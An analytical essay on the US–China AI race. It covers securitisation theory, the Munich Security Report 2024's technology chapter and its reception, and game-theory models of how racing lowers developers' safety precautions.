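# The AI race between the United States and China, and the warnings about it

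## What an AI race and the securitisation of technology mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. Their companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and each government writes its rules with the other in mind. But many of the dangers cross borders. For example, a model from either country could help criminals break into computers. Both governments therefore have some reason to want common standards, meaning rules, tests or technical specifications that both accept.

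The *Munich Security Report 2024*, the yearly publication of the Munich Security Conference, a large meeting on security policy, warned that rivalry could prevent such rules. The warning relies on two ideas from the study of international relations, relative gains and securitisation. The public debate around it uses a looser word, "race", which covers several kinds of contest.

### Relative and absolute gains

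A state's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gains in itself. Its relative gain is what it gains compared with its rival.

Suppose that states A and B consider accepting each other's safety tests for AI products, so that companies need to test only once. The figures here are invented. A's companies would save $4 billion a year and B's would save $7 billion. If A looks only at its own account, it signs. But A may fear that B will turn the extra $3 billion into weapons, or into a lead in the next technology. A simple way to write that fear down is:

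value to A = A's gain − k × (B's gain − A's gain)

Here k measures how much A minds falling behind. With k = 0 the agreement is worth 4 to A. With k = 1 it is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and A still signs. With k = 2 it is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and A turns down an agreement that would have earned it $4 billion a year.

B can rescue the deal by paying A $1.5 billion. Each side then gains $5.5 billion, so the gap disappears and A signs whatever the value of k. A concern with relative gains therefore makes agreement harder and more expensive, but rules it out only in the extreme case where each state cares about nothing except its lead over the other. In that case, the deal without the payment gives A a loss of 3 and B a gain of 3. The two values sum to zero under any deal, so no agreement can look good to both.

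Real negotiators have no such figures, because nobody can know what shared AI knowledge will be worth to a rival in ten years. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) expects cautious governments to respond to this uncertainty by cutting back cooperation with potential adversaries.

### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their view, something becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and other people accept the claim; danger alone is not enough. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to treat something "as an existential threat to a valued referent object" and so accepts a call for urgent and exceptional measures. The referent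 object is whatever the speaker wants to protect, usually the state, though it can also be humanity as a whole.

Applying the theory to a speech or document means asking who declares the threat, what they say is in danger, which audience has to accept the claim, and which measures outside normal politics follow if it does. Until the audience accepts the claim, the declaration is only an attempt, called a "securitising move". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) caution in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that success shows the portrayal was persuasive but doesn't establish whether the state's survival was really at risk.

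On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new official term covers AI in general, not only AI beyond human ability. On the web page *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". It says the nation with the biggest SI "ecosystem" will decide which standards the world uses and will become richer and more secure.

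The speaker is the president's administration. It is much less clear what is in danger, because the statement describes a prize. It does not mention China or describe what would happen to Americans if they lost. Its audience is the American public, including the companies that build data centres and the schoolchildren whom the administration invites to enter a competition. A sister site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists measures such as faster federal permits for data centres and exports of the whole American technology stack, from chips to models to standards. In October Trump added a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the work, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Most of this is industrial policy. The statement is a clear case of race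 framing, which means describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win, but it is incomplete as securitisation.

Other American statements do name a threat. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the speech as an example of language that presents policy choices with several legitimate answers as yes-or-no questions of national survival.

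For China, the clearest recent text is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs the country's main intelligence service. In Cowhig's English version, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Chen warns that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, which the essay calls "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", in the wording of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen also warns that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not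 allege that anyone had used them against China.

The speaker, Chen, is the head of state security, and the warning is about a threat to the political system, which in practice means Communist Party rule. The immediate audience is officials, since Chen published in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and told readers to study and carry out the Party leadership's instructions. The proposed measures are milder than the warning: closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, research on chips and faster legislation. China already required public AI services to pass a security review and register before launch, as Martin notes, so it is hard to say what would count as an exceptional measure there.

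Chen's words do not represent everything Chinese leaders say about AI. Two months earlier, President Xi urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, in a speech to foreign delegates in Shanghai (*Full text*, 2026). The difference in audience probably explains much of the difference in tone. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government uses security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that this risks an inward-looking nationalism that would hurt China's own AI industry. But according to Forsyth's *Book Review*, Zeng concludes in a book on the subject that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security ones. Both claims can be true if the government uses security language partly to get economic policy carried out.

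### When a product rule becomes a security rule

When a facial recognition camera falls under a product rule, regulators ask how often it misidentifies people and whether it protects the buyer's data. Any competent laboratory can run the test, and two countries can agree to accept each other's results. Once governments see the camera as a possible tool of a foreign state, they ask who made it and who can reach its data, and even a perfect test score does not help a manufacturer from a country they distrust.

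Mügge describes this change in general terms, using the European Union's AI rules as the example. Regulators who think commercially want rules to match across borders because that makes trade easier, while those who think about security start to consider relative gains. They share technology and knowledge more reluctantly and cooperate mainly with existing allies. A large market gives a government leverage over product rules, but military and cyber strength count for more in security. Russia's cyber capacities, for example, worried Europeans even before the war in Ukraine, although the country matters little as a buyer or seller of digital technology. Market access also becomes somewhat less useful in bargaining, since a government that has closed its market for security reasons cannot easily offer to open it in return for concessions elsewhere.

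The European Commission deliberately left military AI out of its proposed AI Act, but security arguments entered the debate anyway because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. Mügge wrote while the act was still a draft and treated the outcome as undecided. Mügge also allowed that a government that fears an arms race may become keener on an international agreement than it was when only trade was at stake.

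### Three meanings of "race"

In an arms race, each side reacts to the capabilities the other deploys. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a cycle in which one state demonstrates a new capability and its rivals feel pressure to match it, which can harden each side's view of the other. Such a race has no end point, and a state can take part without hoping to lead. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) finds that Chinese views of military AI focus more on catching up with the United States than on overtaking it.

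In a race to a finishing line, the participants believe that the first to build some decisive system, usually AI far beyond human ability, will keep its advantage for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regards the story of such a race between China and the United States as almost entirely the work of US-associated actors.

Ordinary economic competition is the mildest of the three. Companies and countries try to sell more and better products. Several competitors can prosper at once, and customers benefit. Car makers, for example, compete in this way while still agreeing on crash tests.

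The kind of contest affects what a common standard can do. Economic competitors often want one because it enlarges the market. States in an arms race can both benefit from a limit, provided each can check that the other observes it. Rivals who believe the race has a finishing line have the least room to accept a common rule, since a delay of a few months might make them lose everything, with no chance to recover. American officials mix these meanings when they talk of winning, which suggests a finishing line, and of the size of an "ecosystem", which is a measure of market success. Chen's term "arena" implies rivals but no finishing line.

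### How the race framing took hold before 2024

In 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and foreign observers soon cited the date as evidence of a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) described a constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe, in which the fear of falling behind had become a main motive for research and development. The paper also warned that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely. It argued for this effect without measuring it, but it brought the worry into discussion some years before ChatGPT.

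The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, issued its final report in 2021. The commission treated AI as central to the contest with China and recommended slowing Chinese progress by using chokepoints, stages of a supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls them can cut others off. The rivalry was already prominent in the commission's language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in one of its reports, which they date to 2019. They also labelled passages by theme. Militarisation made up 10.67% of the labels in that report and regulation 3.34%; in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. A defence-minded commission and a White House order serve different purposes, so the contrast does not show a change over time. It does show that before 2024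 the US government discussed AI both in terms of an adversary and as a risk to be managed.

### Four possible effects on a common standard

Rivalry can leave the two countries with no common standard, just as state A above refuses a profitable deal because B would profit more. But the lack of a standard is not enough to show that rivalry is the cause. Governments also fail to agree because ministries are slow, or because nobody yet knows how to test for the danger.

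Standards can also split, with each country writing its own and pressing others to adopt it. The split may be hard to see when both countries use the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the closest terms were "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms. In the Chinese texts, the closest term to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". They conclude that the governments are regulating different things under one name, and that rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. This may overstate the difference, because "evaluation/testing" is second on the Chinese list and "auditor" appears on the American one, so the two governments share at least some concern with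 checking how systems behave.

A third possibility is that both governments agree on a standard and one or both then break it, perhaps because each suspects the other of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed it.

The same convention also shows how fear can produce a standard. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons out of national self-interest and negotiated the treaty afterwards; the United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. They see a similar opportunity in AI where both governments fear the same thing, such as terrorists using a model to design a pathogen. They are less hopeful where each government mainly fears the other, citing Sears's finding that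 such rivalry is the main reason earlier attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity failed.

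## What the Munich Security Report 2024 said about AI and rivalry

The Munich Security Conference has published a report every year since 2015, shortly before its February meeting, to inform discussion among the politicians, officers and executives who attend. The 2024 edition came out in Berlin on 12 February, according to Xinhua's *Munich Security Report voices worries over 'lose-lose dynamics'* (2024). Tobias Bunde, Sophie Eisentraut and Leonard Schütte edited it. It covers four regions and three policy fields, ending with technology.

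The title, "Lose-Lose?", refers to what may happen when governments care more about relative gains than absolute ones. As each protects its own slice of the "pie", the pie shrinks, until the contest is "only about who loses less", the editors write in the executive summary. In the introductory chapter, the Munich Security Conference team concedes that each government's policy may be a rational response to a more hostile world, even though together the policies do damage. Voters seem willing to accept some economic loss. In every G7 country polled, there was strong agreement that the country should depend less on trade with China even at some cost to its prosperity.

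The Munich Security Report 2024 warns about AI in one sentence of its executive summary, which calls global rules on AI and data security much needed and says they "risk falling prey to the securitization of tech". The report doesn't explain how that would happen, and its technology chapter never uses the word "securitization". Readers have to infer the reasoning from the chapter's four arguments, which cover chips, data, AI and the need for cooperation.

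### Chips as instruments of pressure

The chapter is the Munich Security Conference's *Disconnecting the Gordian Node*, seven pages by Jintro Pauly. It begins with semiconductors, because a handful of companies control most steps in making the chips that advanced AI needs. A chart in the full report from the Munich Security Conference gives the shares for three-nanometre chips, the most advanced in 2023:

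- The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.
- TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make all of the chips.
- American companies supply all of the design software, and British and American companies supply 90% of the reusable circuit designs.
- China produces 80% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and has 28% of the plants that assemble, test and package chips.

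Each side can therefore hurt the other, though a 28% share gives much less leverage than a 100% share. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales to China since 2019. Western governments also now subsidise factories at home, with $53 billion in the United States and $43 billion in the European Union, according to Pauly. New factories won't make the supply safe if China can still hold back metals or packaging. Other countries could provide both, but this would be expensive and take years, and producing the metals would cause pollution.

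China's alternative is to make the chips itself. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, had produced seven-nanometre chips for over a year without the most advanced lithography machines. It used "multi-patterning", an inefficient method that builds up a fine pattern through repeated exposures. Pauly doubted that SMIC could reach five or three nanometres. The chapter concludes that de-risking, which means depending less on a rival for selected goods, is sensible but costly, and that a complete separation is hardly possible.

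This is the best-supported part of the chapter, but it is about trade. A government can refuse to sell a chip and still agree with the buyer's government on how to test an AI model. Pauly doesn't show how refusing to sell chips leads to refusing to agree on testing.

### Rival models of data governance

Pauly also argues that China, the EU and the United States are exporting incompatible visions of the internet. China builds 5G networks and undersea cables abroad and has proposed technical standards that would make surveillance easier. Its Data Security Law may also give the government far-reaching access to user data held by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Democracies ignored such risks for years because Chinese equipment was cheap, and only began to restrict it in their 5G networks in 2018.

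The EU and the United States also disagree about regulation. The EU worries that unregulated technology will harm its citizens, while the United States worries that rules will hurt its technology companies. Participants from both sides acknowledged this difference at a conference roundtable in Brussels in September 2023. Many poorer countries avoid choosing a side, and may copy EU rules to make trade easier while buying Chinese infrastructure because they can afford it.

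So the split has at least three sides, and two of them, the United States and the European Union, are allies. Rivalry with China cannot explain why those two lack a shared data law. The surveillance example also complicates the idea that the world needs common rules, because a Chinese standard adopted everywhere would be a common rule but, in Pauly's view, a harmful one.

### The race for AI dominance

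Pauly expects AI to be a major source of national power for decades, mainly because of its military uses. The chapter cites a 2020 simulation in which an AI system beat a US Air Force pilot in air combat, and war games in which swarms of autonomous drones proved essential to defending Taiwan against an invasion. Such simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in a war.

The report prints a quotation beside its text from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt calls the American rivalry with China "the contest of the century" and says "the deciding factor will be innovation power". In his view, advances over the next five to ten years will determine which country gets the upper hand. He wrote this in February 2023, so the decisive period would end between 2028 and 2033, which is close to the idea of a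 race with a finishing line.

Pauly is more careful than Schmidt and writes that it is unclear who is ahead. China produced 40% of the world's AI journal articles in 2021 and the United States 10%. But investors funded 542 new AI start-ups in the United States in 2022, against 160 in China and 293 in the EU and the United Kingdom together.

Both comparisons come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of AI statistics, which has several other measures that Pauly left out:

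| Measure | United States | China | In Pauly's chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI journal articles, 2021 | 10.0% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Share of citations to AI journal articles, 2021 | 15.1% | 29.1% | No |
| Share of AI conference papers, 2021 | 17.2% | 26.2% | No |
| Share of citations to AI conference papers, 2021 | 23.9% | 22.0% | No |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2022 | 542 | 160 | Yes |
| Significant machine-learning systems, 2022 | 16 | 3 | No |
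| Share of authors of large language and multimodal models, 2022 | 54.0% | 8.0% | No |

China's lead is smaller when papers are measured by influence rather than number, and the United States is far ahead on finished systems. The last two rows are the most relevant to who built the best models in 2022, and they make the picture less ambiguous than Pauly suggests. But they depend on someone's judgment of which systems are "significant", and they count a system for a country if even one of its authors worked there.

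More recent figures show that the number of start-ups is a poor guide to which country will have the better model a few years later. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. In 2022 its lead over China had been a little over three to one. Yet the gap in model performance almost closed. American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Private investment, which was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, has the same weakness and also leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending.

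None of these numbers measures how well an army uses AI, which they would have to do to support the argument about national power. They also don't show how much the two supposed rivals work together. Stanford HAI counted about 10,500 US–Chinese collaborations on AI publications in 2021, two and a half times as many as for the next pair of countries. That was only 2.1% more than the year before, the slowest growth since 2010. The slowdown might reflect political tension or the pandemic, which was in its second year.

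### Where the harms come from

"An unregulated AI race carries risks of its own", Pauly writes. The chapter supports this with a chart of AI incidents and controversies, which rose from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. Stanford HAI, which supplied the chart, attributed the growth to wider use of AI and greater awareness of misuse, neither of which has much to do with a race between states. The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index lists 362 documented incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The older series also includes controversies, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one trend.

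The phrase "unregulated AI race" combines two possible causes, a lack of rules and a contest between states. The examples need sorting.

Pauly mentions biased software for recruitment and fraud detection, citing Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which favoured men, and a Dutch scandal over government algorithms. Neither case involved a foreign rival, and a national law can deal with such cases without China's agreement.

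Fake images and videos are only partly a problem of rivalry between states. Russia spreads disinformation as part of its conflict with the West, but domestic politicians and scammers can use the same tools.

The chapter also warns that criminals could get instructions for chemical weapons from generative AI. Rivalry could make these criminals harder to stop, because restricting such models in one country achieves little if another country lets anyone download them. This is the clearest example of why countries need a common standard.

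The dangers most closely tied to rivalry are weapons that act unpredictably and weapons that kill without enough human control to hold anyone responsible. A state that fears its opponent will deploy them first has a reason to cut testing short.

Most of the chapter's examples support regulation in general. Pauly does connect the risks to the race, arguing that policy-makers who focus on winning may underestimate them, but the only source for this is a news report in which the Pentagon's chief information officer warned against pausing AI development. One official's opinion about a pause is weak evidence of what policy-makers as a group neglect.

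### The first rules and the call for an equilibrium

Pauly found some encouragement in three events of late 2023. In October, President Biden issued an executive order that announced standards for testing new AI systems and required developers to share the results with the government. In November, China, the EU and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on AI risks, at a summit in Britain. Pauly noted that the declaration still had to lead to concrete international regulation. In December, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI Act, which restricts AI uses according to their risk.

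The declaration was the only one of these texts that both the United States and China signed. The AI Act and the order applied to different markets, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 16 October 2023, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "weaponizing trade and tech issues", and the next day the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Both governments still signed the joint text on safety when the Bletchley summit opened two weeks later, on 1 November, perhaps because it was not binding.

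The chapter ends with a call for "an equilibrium between unavoidable competition and indispensable cooperation". Pauly wants states, even rivals, to look for areas where both sides can gain, and says there is a "moral imperative" to cooperate on AI regulation. The chapter doesn't identify those areas in AI or the concessions each side should make.

The moral claim is in tension with the report's introduction. If each government is responding rationally to a hostile world, telling it that the result is bad for humanity doesn't change its situation. The earlier formula for relative gains, which subtracts k times B's extra gain from A's gain, suggests what would change it.

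Suppose, again with invented figures, that a common rule on dangerous models would spare each state a $10 billion disaster. Both gain equally, so the rule is worth 10 to A however much A minds falling behind (k). Now suppose the rule also slows development, costing A, the leader, $4 billion and B only $1 billion. A gains 6 and B gains 9, so the rule is worth 6 − 3k to A. A signs if k = 1 but refuses if k = 3, even though the rule would still have saved it from the disaster.

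By this reasoning, an agreement is most likely to succeed when both states face about the same danger and would give up about as much to prevent it. Each must also be able to check that the other complies, because the reasoning holds only if both do. The history of biological weapons fits this account, since states had self-interested reasons to give them up before the treaty existed.

Moral language may still have an effect. Securitisation theory allows for threats to humanity as a whole, and a public that accepted that humanity was in danger might punish a government for refusing to talk, which would lower k in the formula. Pauly doesn't make this argument, though it is probably the most charitable reading of the phrase.

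### Xiao Qian's response

The fullest Chinese reaction came from Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, who attended the 2024 conference. In *Will Technology Make a Safer World?*, Xiao (2024) accepted much of Pauly's account, including the need for cooperation on AI rules, but accused the conference of ignoring that need. Organisers held many of the AI discussions behind closed doors with few or no Chinese participants. Speakers described technology as a fight between democracy and autocracy and, in Xiao's view, confused competition between political systems with competition between technologies. The report had raised the question of who would be held responsible for war crimes committed by autonomous weapons, but Xiao heard no effective discussion of this question in Munich.

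At one panel, Xiao asked whether the speakers would work more closely with China on AI governance. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission favoured dialogue. Alex Karp, the head of the American data company Palantir, rejected any cooperation and called it naive to think that anyone could clearly separate civilian from military technology. Kurt Sievers, who ran the Dutch chipmaker NXP, thought the distinction was still necessary and wanted cooperation on civilian technology.

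Karp's objection is a serious argument against technology transfer, because if every civilian advance also helps an army, nothing is safe to share. It is a weaker argument against common rules, because two governments can agree to keep a dangerous model from the public without sharing it with each other.

On the opening day of the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies, including OpenAI, Google and TikTok, promised to fight deceptive AI content in elections. According to the conference's *Technology* page, the number is now 25. American companies and a Chinese-owned one accepted the same commitment, but it was voluntary, and Xiao reports that participants found it vague.

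Xiao was harsher in a separate commentary in Chinese. According to the summary in China Policy's *PRC expert on the Munich Security Report 2024* (2024), Xiao compared the report to a doctor who can diagnose an illness but cannot prescribe a remedy. Xiao also found the report's advice contradictory, because it rejects zero-sum thinking but divides the world into "like-minded" states and others. The editors do recommend both closer cooperation among friends and a search for common ground with rivals. These are compatible if one knows which subjects call for which approach, but the report has no test for deciding that.

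The same complaint applies to Xiao, whose English article ends with a call for dialogue and for a balance between "inevitable competition and indispensable cooperation". That is almost Pauly's conclusion, and it is just as short of specific proposals. Xiao also doesn't answer the chapter's criticism of Chinese surveillance standards and data law. In a commentary for China-US Focus, Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at the Tsinghua centre, took the report mainly as a sign of European anxiety.

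### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The next two editions largely dropped the subject. The 2025 report, "Multipolarization", devoted its chapters to individual powers. In the chapter *China*, Carr and Köhler (2025) mention American chip controls and cite a ranking that puts China first in 37 of 44 critical technologies, a much more confident picture than Pauly's. They don't discuss AI rules or risks.

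Chinese experts received that report more favorably. Xiao told CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, that earlier titles such as "Lose-Lose?" had often conveyed Western anxiety and that the new theme marked a change of tone. China Policy's *Munich Security Report 2025 less criticism than before* (2025) links the milder reception to Beijing's efforts to improve relations with the EU. Such reactions probably reflect Chinese diplomacy as well as the content of the reports.

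By 2026 the editors were most worried about Washington. *Munich Security Report 2026* (Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on Europe, the Indo-Pacific, the global economy and development aid, but none on technology. It is titled "Under Destruction" and warns of "wrecking-ball politics", which TRT World's *Trump's 'bulldozer politics' threatens global order, Munich Security Report warns* (2026) connects with Trump's treatment of the international order. This suggests another reason common AI rules might fail, which the 2024 chapter did not consider. A government that distrusts international rules in general may reject one without much thought about what a rival would gain from it.

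## A game-theory model of why racing reduces safety

The Munich report's technology chapter had little evidence that governments focused on winning neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), gives a reason why they might. It models how careful a developer can be without losing to a less careful rival. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it or challenge it.

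### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

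The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster,
- 1 − e for a team whose rival wins without a disaster,
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is in effect what a team loses if its rival wins, divided by what it loses in a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad for it as defeat therefore has an enmity of 0.1, however much it dislikes the rival.

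### How careful the leader can be

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower can let the leader win, in which case the leader's AI works with probability s and the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can win by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, in which case its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ.

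Overtaking pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety only up to

s = min(1, Δ/e)

This is the formula in the paper. For example, when Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, if the leader chooses s = 0.5, the follower gets 0.25 by holding back and about 0.3 by overtaking, so it overtakes. At s = 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses s = 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster.

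| Enmity (e), with a lead of 0.2 | Highest safety the leader can keep | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Full safety requires a lead Δ at least as large as e. This is one way to state the political argument that a large lead gives a country time for safety. But Δ has no unit outside the game-theory model, so nobody can plug in a measured gap between American and Chinese AI models.

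The same reasoning shows how a common standard could reduce the risk, although Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case. If inspectors held both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5, with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader could go up to 0.7 and still win, because the follower would have to drop below 0.5 to overtake. The risk would fall from 80% to 30%. If the leader adopted 0.7 without a rule for its rival, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.5.

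### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that capability matters much more than skimping on safety. When all capabilities are known and both e and µ are 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when more teams compete.

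Their most surprising result is about information. For two teams, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams may find they are nearly level, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay ahead, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the middle column. In the last column, µ is so small that every team is weak, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

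This is a problem for common standards, because inspectors who check compliance may also reveal how close the rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so two exactly equal teams abandon all safety even if they hardly mind losing, which is hard to believe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Its parameter m measures how reliably the better performer wins. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to the 2013 result, min(1, Δ/e).

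The equations have a simple solution when the two states are equal. A small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the half of cases the state would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when (m/4) × s × e = 1/2, so s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With m = 6 and e = 0.5, s is 2/3 and the risk is 33%, compared with 100% in the older model.

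Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. No one knows whether AI development is more predictable than that.

They illustrate both possibilities with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy intensified this race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 also set off a race, because it showed Washington that its rival was slightly ahead. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but about one case per situation is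 too few to test the model.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

Later authors disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that may each do best by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. They assume that exactly one country is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. When both countries believe the harms outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race.

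*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the situation a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so it needs to find out what the other will do. A common standard with inspections would help much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains by cheating even if it is sure its rival complies.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how the harm from a disaster, relative to the benefit of winning safely, affects whether states race or pause. Pausing carries no risk, while a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a disaster. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays little part, the paper's formulas predict that both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only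 if it expects the other to pause. Above that, each pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do.

These thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10 in the 2013 model, so the fear in the newer model is essentially the same kind. The newer model differs mainly in that it allows for luck and gives each state only two choices. Its version of a pause is also generous, because one of the pausing states still wins safely in the end, whereas under a real moratorium it might be that neither wins.

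*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is, because the shared loss cancels out when they compare moving now with waiting. That makes sense if a state expects its rival to launch an equally dangerous system anyway, but less so if the rival would wait too. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what each government believes about the other, which can't be derived from a formula.

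### A race without a finishing line

A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that AI competition has no finish line. Knowledge also leaks to rivals, so racing ahead often speeds them up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the stable outcome is "pacing", in which firms that are level wait for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

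In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a secret lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result, where the race happens once and knowing that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners. When the contest continues, the same knowledge lets each side catch cheating early and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. A continuing contest seems closer to the present, with companies releasing new models every few months, though it would fit less well if one system gave its owner a permanent advantage.

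Even a verified pause may not last. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a follower six months behind who cheats at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The inputs are assumptions, so the decimals mean little, but an agreement that was safe to sign could plausibly become unsafe to keep unless inspections improve.

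### Whether safety always costs speed

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release models has also created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. If that is right, developers can gain some safety without losing speed. Suppose they can reach a safety level of 0.5 this way. The leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1 can then keep a safety level of 0.7, just as it could under the inspected minimum.

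It therefore matters a great deal how much safety, and what kind, developers can provide without losing ground to competitors. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone else make a pathogen, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

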